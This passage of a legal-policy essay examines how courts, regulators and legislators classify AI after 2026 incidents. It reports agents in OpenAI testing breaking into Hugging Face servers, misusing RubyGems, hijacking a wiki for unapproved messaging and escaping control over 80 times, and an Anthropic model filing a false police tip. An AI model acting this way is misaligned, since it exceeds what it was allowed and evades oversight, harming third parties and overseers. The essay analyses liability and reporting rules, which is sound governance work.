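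A negligence claim is weakest on the kind of loss suffered. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak, since the leak had cost them only money. Hugging Face would reply that the agents took control of its servers, which is more like damage to property. However, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the same court held that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass on Intel's computers because they had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their operation. Running unauthorised code on a company's servers is considerably more intrusive than sending email, but OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's servers kept working.

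A claim against AISI would be different again. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and it concedes in its report that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. But the software maintainer who refused the malicious code lost little more than time.

### California's own lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition on 16 November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as a factory's pollution of a river. It does not require a product, a customer or a bodily injury. The comparison with pollution fits the objection in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the public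 has to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This is sensible for a claimant, because the more mysterious the agents' behaviour seems, the more easily the company can argue that nobody could have prevented it. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has.

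The unfair competition claim is about what OpenAI told users and the public about its testing, much like Florida's claim about ChatGPT's safety. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, an injunction and the surrender of profits. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If a court counted each occasion as one violation, the penalty would be little more than $200,000. If it counted each user OpenAI had misled, the penalty could be far larger.

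### The AI Act's "serious incident"

Lawsuits reveal information slowly, so officials depend heavily on what companies must report. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results. In the RubyGems case in the table, OpenAI's agents misused a public registry of software packages in May 2026.

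| Result | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to health | No | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No lasting disruption | The registry stopped new sign-ups for four days, then reopened them |
| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the private data identified people | Unlikely, if the agents collected only public information |
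| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The opening words are easy to satisfy, because a model connected to tools in a test is an AI system and "indirectly" would cover harm that followed from stolen passwords.

The word "irreversible" makes the infrastructure criterion very narrow. A hospital or power company that restores its systems from a backup has not suffered an irreversible disruption, however severe the disruption was. Almost any cyberattack from which the victim recovers would therefore fall outside the criterion. It is also doubtful that Hugging Face and RubyGems count as critical infrastructure.

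The part of the Act's definition on fundamental rights is more likely to apply, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. In other incidents that Stanciuc describes, agents allegedly reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. If EU data protection law covered those employees, the definition might apply even though nobody lost money. A regulator would still have to identify which obligation had been broken. The organisation whose systems the agents entered had a duty to keep the records secure, while OpenAI would have broken a different rule by collecting them without a legal basis.

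The property limb of the definition depends on whether data is property and whether copying data harms it. The Act settles neither point. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on the definition covers only high-risk systems and leaves out reports about general-purpose models.

On cybersecurity, the Commission reads the reporting duty more widely than the definition suggests. The code of practice it has endorsed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that appears in none of the definition's four limbs. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in easily fits the five-day category. OpenAI has signed the whole code, but a developer that had not signed could insist on the Act's narrower wording.

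A report under the code should also set out the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the company has done in response, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to a comparison of reporting rules by Future of Life Institute (2025).

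### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It filed no formal report about the RubyGems attack, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). RubyGems had noticed the attack when it happened. The registry had to remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), but apparently did not know who was responsible. Four months later, three outside researchers connected the attack to OpenAI, partly because many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but said they had been doing harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

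The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI may have failed to find the attack in its own records, or may have known and kept quiet. The difference matters under the code because the deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that does not look for such attacks has nothing to report. Euractiv suggests another possibility, that OpenAI interprets "serious" narrowly and reports only the worst cases.

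A third case is harder to classify. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, wrote about 18,000 posts on it and used it to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that neither of the code's deadlines clearly applies to misbehaviour without consequences. Waymo benefited from a similar gap when its cars drove past school buses without hitting anyone.

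Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. In early September, a named Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson's statement seems the better evidence, though a report sent months late would help explain the disagreement.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, because the main model was never on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that the Act exempts testing before market release and ties the reporting duty to market access. The AI Office may be able to get around this exemption through GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role, because the exemption does not cover a model that is already on sale.

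The AI Office turned its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic into formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other subjects, the requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can also fine them for incomplete answers.

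### California's 50 deaths or a billion dollars

The United States has no federal law that would have made OpenAI disclose such incidents, as Fortune (2026) reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define the term in the same way. It covers:

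- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to bring it out.

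The Hugging Face break-in is far below the numerical thresholds. If cleanup cost $2 million per organisation, a single incident would have to affect more than 500 organisations for the total to exceed $1 billion.

California's reporting law covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt. The state's lawyers accuse OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times, but the law may not have required the company to report any of these incidents. This is probably one reason the attorney general sued over nuisance and unfair competition.

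Deception is the remaining test, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find each part of it uncertain. The agents got round restrictions, but that may not count as deception, since a locksmith who picks a lock deceives nobody. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, but not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show, because the actual harm was so far from mass death or destruction.

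OpenAI's August account somewhat strengthens the case for reporting. It describes agents communicating through channels the company had not approved, and it calls the break-in a "warning shot" about models capable of real loss of control. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would have some difficulty telling the state that the risk had not materially increased. But under the statute, a report is due within 15 days of discovery, and OpenAI needed about five weeks to publish these findings. The underlying problem, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that a developer must know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether it has to report it.

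California would not have learned much even from a mandatory report, which needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

### How officials found out instead

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it noticed suspicious activity. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had also informed federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Bonta followed in September. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

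A coalition of 15 states also demanded information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, wrongly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The mistake is understandable because the announcement is filed under fraud protection and consumer alerts, and consumer protection law mostly deals with things that companies release.

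The order of events is disputed. Stanciuc writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI said in an August post that an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to connect its models to the attack, and that they then informed Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its models were involved.

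### Proposed changes to reporting

Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They would also require reports of incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or expose security failures. The Hugging Face incident would qualify on almost all of these grounds, and the RubyGems and wiki incidents would qualify at least as unexpected behaviour. States could keep the current thresholds for more burdensome disclosures.

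They would also shift the emphasis from released models to the models companies use internally, which are often more capable and may run with fewer safeguards. If companies reported on these models regularly, they would be less tempted to rush an assessment just before a release. Agencies would get powers to investigate and to adjust the reporting rules as they learn more about incidents. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets, and states could share important findings with the federal government, a practice some state laws now restrict.

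The objection to a wider reporting duty is that officials would receive far more reports than they could read. The word "unexpected" would also cover many incidents, because these systems often surprise their developers. Arnold and Llerena partly answer this by keeping the reports short and letting companies combine them. An agency could handle reports of the more than 80 losses of control at one company, and a table of them would show whether they were becoming more frequent. Companies that don't notice their own incidents are a harder problem. Anthropic found its three only because it reread old records after OpenAI's announcement, so requiring companies to search their records may be more useful than lowering the reporting threshold.

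### A false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was a statement, an action and a failure of a test, so the classifications give different results for it than for the break-ins.

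Speech law would first address the false statement in the tip. If the tip accused a named person, that person might have a defamation claim, because the statement reached a police officer and a false accusation of murder is seriously damaging. If it named nobody, nobody could bring that claim. Offences of false reporting would also be of little use, since they normally require a person who knows that the report is false.

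An investigator who focused on the action would find no break-in. The police had invited the public to use the form, so submitting it was probably not unauthorised access, and anti-hacking law would be even less useful than in the Hugging Face case. A product claim would be stronger in one respect, because Anthropic had already released Haiku 4.5. But the police marked the tip as spam, and product law does not compensate for the loss of a few minutes of an officer's time.

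In a negligence case, a court could examine how the test was run, including why an agent could reach a live police website and why nobody was watching when it did. Those are the right questions for preventing another false tip, but the police have little reason to sue without a loss.

On the facts Anthropic disclosed, the tip would not have triggered either reporting law, because it caused no deaths or property damage and deceived the police rather than the developer. Philadelphia's police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A detective who took the tip seriously could have spent those two months investigating the wrong person.

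## Does the label steer attention or follow it?

Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip that its model had sent to Philadelphia's police. A different legal label for the model would hardly have shortened that delay, because the company itself had not noticed. The claim that AI's classification shapes what authorities see therefore needs testing. It can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

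1. Under each category, a court or regulator has to answer a fixed set of questions.
2. Authorities mostly gather the facts that those questions require.
3. They rarely apply several categories to the same system at once.
4. The label therefore shapes which risks they see.

### Questions and facts

The claim about fixed questions holds up well. In the Hugging Face case, a court hearing a defamation claim would look for a false statement, while one hearing a product liability claim would look for a defect. But the questions overlap. A Los Angeles judge refused to call Meta's service a product, yet a jury still examined its design because much the same facts were relevant under negligence law.

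The claim about gathering facts is strongest for courts. Judges see mostly what the parties bring them, and the parties collect what they have to prove or rebut. The claim also fits regulators with a narrow remit. Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images, but not the separate Grok service that created them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the best counterexample to the idea that the label steers attention. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy, and can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of anything. When it opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, it did not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The public was already paying attention to the subject because Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI the month before.

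Even the FTC's powers cover some harms better than others. A practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A chatbot that harms children easily fits this definition, but an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test fits it poorly because that company was not a customer.

### Several labels at once

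The claim that authorities rarely apply several categories at once is the weakest of the three, and for American litigation it is false. Claimants there can plead alternative theories even if they contradict one another. Scott Winters brought eight claims and Florida ten. In Europe, Google's AI Overviews come under two sets of rules at once. The claim is more accurate about agencies, since most enforce only a few statutes.

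The argument can still hold without this premise, but it is weaker. Judges narrow cases as they proceed, and Derek Mobley's suit against Workday now depends on one of several theories. More importantly, adding labels helps only if one of them covers the failure. If the supplier in the bookkeeping example can restore its records, it has little to sue for under any label.

### Metaphors in earlier technology policy

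The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, makes the broadest case that labels steer attention. Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, from "black box" and "brain" to "weapon" and "electricity", and lists what each emphasises to policymakers. "Black box", for instance, draws attention to opacity but can hide the human decisions behind a system.

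Maas describes five stages at which a metaphor can matter. It can influence what engineers build, which academic fields study the results, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and judges treat the technology. He gives historical examples of several. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which expanded its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. People who call data "oil" treat it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, while those who call it "labour" argue that it belongs to the people who generate it. In the mid-2000s, American courts compared search engines to newspaper editorials in cases about censorship.

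He also argues that treating AI as a product suggests that product safety rules will suffice, although they may miss risks that arise during development. His review predates the 2026 break-ins, but the point applies directly to them because OpenAI's main model was still in testing at the time.

The examples show that a metaphor can influence policy, but not how often it does. Maas picked cases where the metaphor seemed to matter, and the military might have wanted a cyber command whatever it called the internet. Unlike a legal classification, a metaphor does not determine which rules apply, and policymakers can drop it at will.

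### Experiments on wording

Maas himself warns that metaphors have limited influence, citing an experiment about crime. *Metaphors We Think With* (2011) found that readers who saw crime described as a "beast" preying on a city favoured tougher enforcement more often than readers who saw it described as a "virus". Most people in both groups still preferred enforcement.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four follow-up experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem" and found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement whichever word the text used. However, only the fourth experiment had enough participants to detect a small effect reliably. The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of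 Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found the effect again after updating their measures of public opinion. The effect, if it exists, is probably small.

Results for AI are mixed too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans who had read articles about AI. Some articles used humanlike language, such as "how they think", and others used plainer wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility for harm and fear of losing control, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings. A separate text about AI's dangers made readers more pessimistic about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

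A description seems to matter more when it changes AI's role in a story. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described the AI used to make a picture as either an artist or an artist's tool. When they called it an artist, participants gave more responsibility to the AI and to the person who had created its algorithm, and less to the artist who had used it. Legal classification resembles this experiment more than Hou's, because it also assigns roles.

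The facts can have a similar effect without any label. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user's role at about 51 and the AI's at about 80. People evidently notice autonomous misbehaviour when someone describes it clearly.

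In the experiment closest to a courtroom, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors and judge two of four accidents each. In one accident, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI, and 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

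One juror originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company would have had 55% if it had taken over its AI's share. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Some of this would happen if jurors only scaled up the remaining shares, since that raises everyone's percentage. After accounting for this, the shift remained in 27% of judgments.

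This is the best experimental evidence that a legal status can redirect blame when the facts stay the same. But no comparison group divided the fault twice without the instruction, so some jurors may simply have had second thoughts. The experiment also tested whom people blame, while the argument is about which risks authorities notice.

### Which risks AI documents mention

If familiar categories direct attention, risks that fit them should appear more often in AI laws and policies. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check. It analyses 684 federal documents, including proposals, from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An AI model rated how thoroughly each document dealt with each of 24 risks.

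| Risk | Documents that mention it | Those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

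Hung and colleagues find that risks matching established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, tend to get more attention, which supports the argument that legal classification shapes which risks regulators see. But toxic content and AI pursuing its own goals are tied at 38, whereas toxic content should appear more often if content harm were generally easier to see than autonomous misbehaviour. More of the documents on toxic content contain detailed measures, though with so few documents the difference could be chance. False information gets much more attention than either.

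One limit of the figures is that AGORA mostly leaves out general laws, such as those on defamation, product liability and hacking, which are the categories at issue here. This matters for finance, which experts rated extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Fewer than 30% of the documents in any risk area mention finance, but banks already have to follow many rules that never mention AI.

The classification is also imperfect. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot for this work, checked AI models against human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the high ranking of "governance failure" is not usable because the software interpreted the term too poorly. The collection that Hung and colleagues used ends on 20 January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face announcement.

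Other mappings do not settle the question. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws and other instruments against 29 risks. The average score was 0.64 out of 3, but the scores are one person's judgments. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) derives a list of risk sources from the EU AI Act and uses it to check existing risk lists, so its method cannot reveal a risk that the Act leaves out.

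### Judges who start from the result

American legal realists of the early twentieth century argued that judges often decide who should win and then find a rule to justify it. On that view, judges choose the label to fit what they have already noticed. Some of the AI cases fit this account. The Hangzhou court cited the needs of innovation as one reason for calling a chatbot a service. The Munich court asked whom the publishers could sue if Google were only an intermediary, and Judge Lin asked much the same question about job applicants if Workday escaped liability.

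Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule under which a small change in fault has a large financial effect, such as one that gives nothing to victims who are at least 50% at fault. Jurors who cared mainly about the result could move the victim from 50% to 49%. One did, and another raised a company's share from 10% to 51%, the threshold for making it liable for the full damages. But only 10 of 258 judgments by jurors who had learned the rule crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 by jurors who had not. Those who explained their change generally cited the facts rather than the money, so the reasons people give may not reveal what moved them.

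Mock jurors dividing fault are a poor substitute for judges choosing a category, so the experiment is weak evidence against the realists. Their objection is strong for the first case about a new technology but weaker afterwards, because a classification has effects that perhaps nobody wanted. For example, when the EU's highest court classified Uber as transport, the European Commission also lost its right to advance notice of national restrictions.

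### What companies call their systems

Companies behave as if labels matter. Maas notes that social media firms have resisted being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies", because the name can affect which rules apply to them.

AI companies also describe their systems differently to different audiences. OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and gave users an on-screen warning that it can make mistakes. In court, it called ChatGPT a text predictor incapable of the intent that Nippon Life alleges. These descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI emphasises ChatGPT's limits when somebody wants to hold the company liable. Air Canada went further and denied responsibility for its own chatbot's answers.

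Authorities can limit this tactic by looking at what a company tells its customers. The Chinese court in the automatic braking case did so, and the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI take advertisements into account as well as terms of service.

Disputes over labels are good evidence that labels affect who pays. They are weaker evidence that labels affect what regulators notice, since a company facing a large damages claim would contest the label even if regulators already knew all the facts.

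### Other explanations for a blind spot

Missing evidence explains some of the 2026 cases better than any label. Some victims had not noticed the break-ins, and RubyGems apparently did not know who had attacked it. Novelty matters too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that a risk may get little coverage because the topic is immature, because no technical or legal framework exists for it, or because it fits badly with established regulatory concepts. Only nine federal documents mention interacting agents, which few people were using when officials wrote most of the documents.

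Political choice may also explain which risks regulators see. California's reporting law was written for advanced AI, so its drafters did not have to use an existing legal category. They still required reports of loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt. Lobbying may have influenced such choices. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes how interested groups promote economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI. Lobbying and labels are not fully separate explanations, though, because lobbying can include arguing about what AI is.

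Legislators can also pay attention to AI before anyone has classified it. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Stories about AI engaged legislators as effectively as expert information did, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

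The label therefore strongly influences what happens once a case is under way, such as which documents the parties collect and which losses count, but it has much less influence on who notices a problem first. Taxi drivers noticed it first in Barcelona, a viral video alerted the school police in Austin, and Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems. OpenAI reported that break-in to the EU's AI Office, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covered the main model involved.

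A better test is about to begin in Europe, because Germany has adopted the new liability directive's rule that software is a product and Austria has not yet done so. If German courts start to find design faults in AI systems that Austrian courts miss, the product label may be part of the reason. But the directive also makes defects easier to prove, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the label from that of the new evidence rules.

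## Laws that attach duties to the developer or the event

A legislature can regulate AI without deciding whether it is a product, a service, speech or an agent. It can put duties on the companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, whatever people use those models for. Or it can make a company pay when its AI causes a particular kind of harm. American legislators proposed both kinds of law in 2026, and some bills combine them.

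### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue for regulating companies based on characteristics such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Banking supervisors similarly examine a whole bank rather than individual loans. Most AI laws, by contrast, apply depending on how somebody uses a system or how much computing power went into training a model.

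The main advantage of placing duties on the developer is that they can cover risks that don't come from anything it sells, which make up much of its total risk. A developer may run a dangerous test, fail to protect its model weights from theft, or rely on an unreleased model for its own research. If the duty lay on OpenAI as a company, there would be no dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A spending threshold also spares start-ups from these duties.

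The obvious objection is that spending is a poor measure of danger. The small firm that built the bookkeeping agent would never spend close to $1 billion, and a cheap model trained on an expensive model's answers can acquire some of its abilities. A company could also move risky work into an affiliate, although legislators can write rules that cover companies under common control. And a company may have sound procedures while its model still misbehaves.

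A law can regulate the company lightly. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, combines transparency about frontier systems with ordinary common-law liability and includes a three-year "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

### RAISE, FRONTIER and MONITOR

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it mixes the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with large revenues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these state laws with the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft that led to the FRONTIER Act.

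| | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with large revenues | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and spending | Developers of advanced models |
| What must they assess? | Catastrophic risk, under a framework they write themselves | Catastrophic risk, with independent audits in the higher tiers | Safety, with independent verifiers, to get approval |
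| Does internal use count? | Yes, the framework must address it | Yes, and officials could suspend it in an emergency | Approval is for release, so perhaps not |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, not yet in force | Introduced on 23 July, since revised | Introduced in the Senate |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued for tiers because "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as Representative Scott Franklin puts it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The June draft shows that the tiers are hard to draw. It covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which would have exempted a laboratory that had raised billions but sold nothing. The July version removed that minimum from the lowest tier.

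That version also defined a reportable incident more broadly than the states do. It required any loss of control to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But it gave officials no power to demand documents afterwards, and the report could be very short.

Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals because it sets no binding safety standards. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the other two proposals don't override them either.

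Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. A licence requirement gives officials much more power than a reporting duty, but a developer can do a lot with a model before applying for a licence.

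The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, does cover models at that stage. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials could limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

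The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". She evidently noticed these incidents without relying on a legal category. The draft will have no legal effect unless a member introduces it and Congress passes it. Bills already introduced, including the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in early January. Democrats, who sponsor most of these proposals, will then take control.

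### Reservoirs, explosives and AI

Legislators who would rather start from the harm can borrow the rule of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting and storing explosives. Unlike a product claim, it requires no defect, sale or customer. American courts developed the rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that a mill owner had commissioned on his land. The water broke through disused mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself.

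Under the third Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use.

AI development may not meet the condition that significant risk remains even when reasonable care is taken. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the company that had shipped it, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could make a similar argument about Hugging Face, since it calculated that the monitoring software it left off would have raised the alarm in time. The defence would be awkward because it admits carelessness, but it would keep the case within negligence law. The best counterargument is that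 some risk would remain even with good monitoring, because nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its instructions.

Whether frontier models are in common use is also disputed. Only a few companies develop them, but a huge number of people use them. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity supply as common even where a single company runs all the wires, because the wires reach nearly everyone. A court could treat ChatGPT the same way, but it might reach a different result for an experimental model that only its developer's staff can use.

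The doctrine also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability when distant blasting frightened a farmer's mink into killing their young. If a court considered frontier AI abnormally dangerous because it might help somebody make a biological weapon, that ruling would not help someone a chatbot had defamed.

### The strict liability model bill

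A legislature can avoid these arguments by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would. It is a model bill for states to adopt, and a companion to the Institute's bill that treats frontier models as products. It applies to "catastrophic harm", meaning any of these:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness for 500 people;
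- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The last figure covers damage over 12 months, and deaths and injuries can also be totalled over that period. A developer would be liable without proof of fault or defect. It could not argue that the model had acted autonomously, a defence that California already bars. Other frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly liable, but ordinary deployers, users and universities would be exempt. The developer could not use a contract to make its business customers pay instead.

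The bill suits autonomous misbehaviour better than most product rules do because liability does not depend on release. If a model under test shut down a state's power grid, the developer would owe damages even though it had not sold the model to anyone. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims cannot prove a defect when the evidence is locked inside a few laboratories. That is true, but victims of small harms face the same problem, and the bill does nothing for them.

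Content harm could count too, since the bill adds together deaths from all of one developer's models. Suppose 100 users killed themselves within a year after conversations with one company's chatbots. Each family could sue without proving a defect, but it would have to show that the chatbots had caused all 100 deaths, because the bill doesn't apply to fewer.

### Unintended actions against strangers

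Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft of 7 October, is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's draft might help victims whose losses are too small for such a framework.

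The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bookkeeping example fits this almost exactly, because the agent deleted the records of a supplier, which is a third party, and nobody intended it to. The draft would also help Hugging Face, which would not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in.

Most legal categories make harmful statements easier to detect than harmful actions, but this rule would probably do the reverse. Scott Winters was ChatGPT's user, not a third party. In the Florida State University case, the victims were third parties, but the gunman allegedly wanted ChatGPT's help, so OpenAI would say that ChatGPT had done nothing unintended to them.

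"Unintended" will be difficult to apply. OpenAI's testers asked the agents to hack but did not ask them to attack Hugging Face, so whether the attack was unintended would depend on how precisely a court described the instruction. Courts in product cases make a similar choice when they decide how precisely a developer should have foreseen the harm. A court would also have to decide whose intention matters if the developer forbids something that the user requests.

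### Would liability discourage developers from looking?

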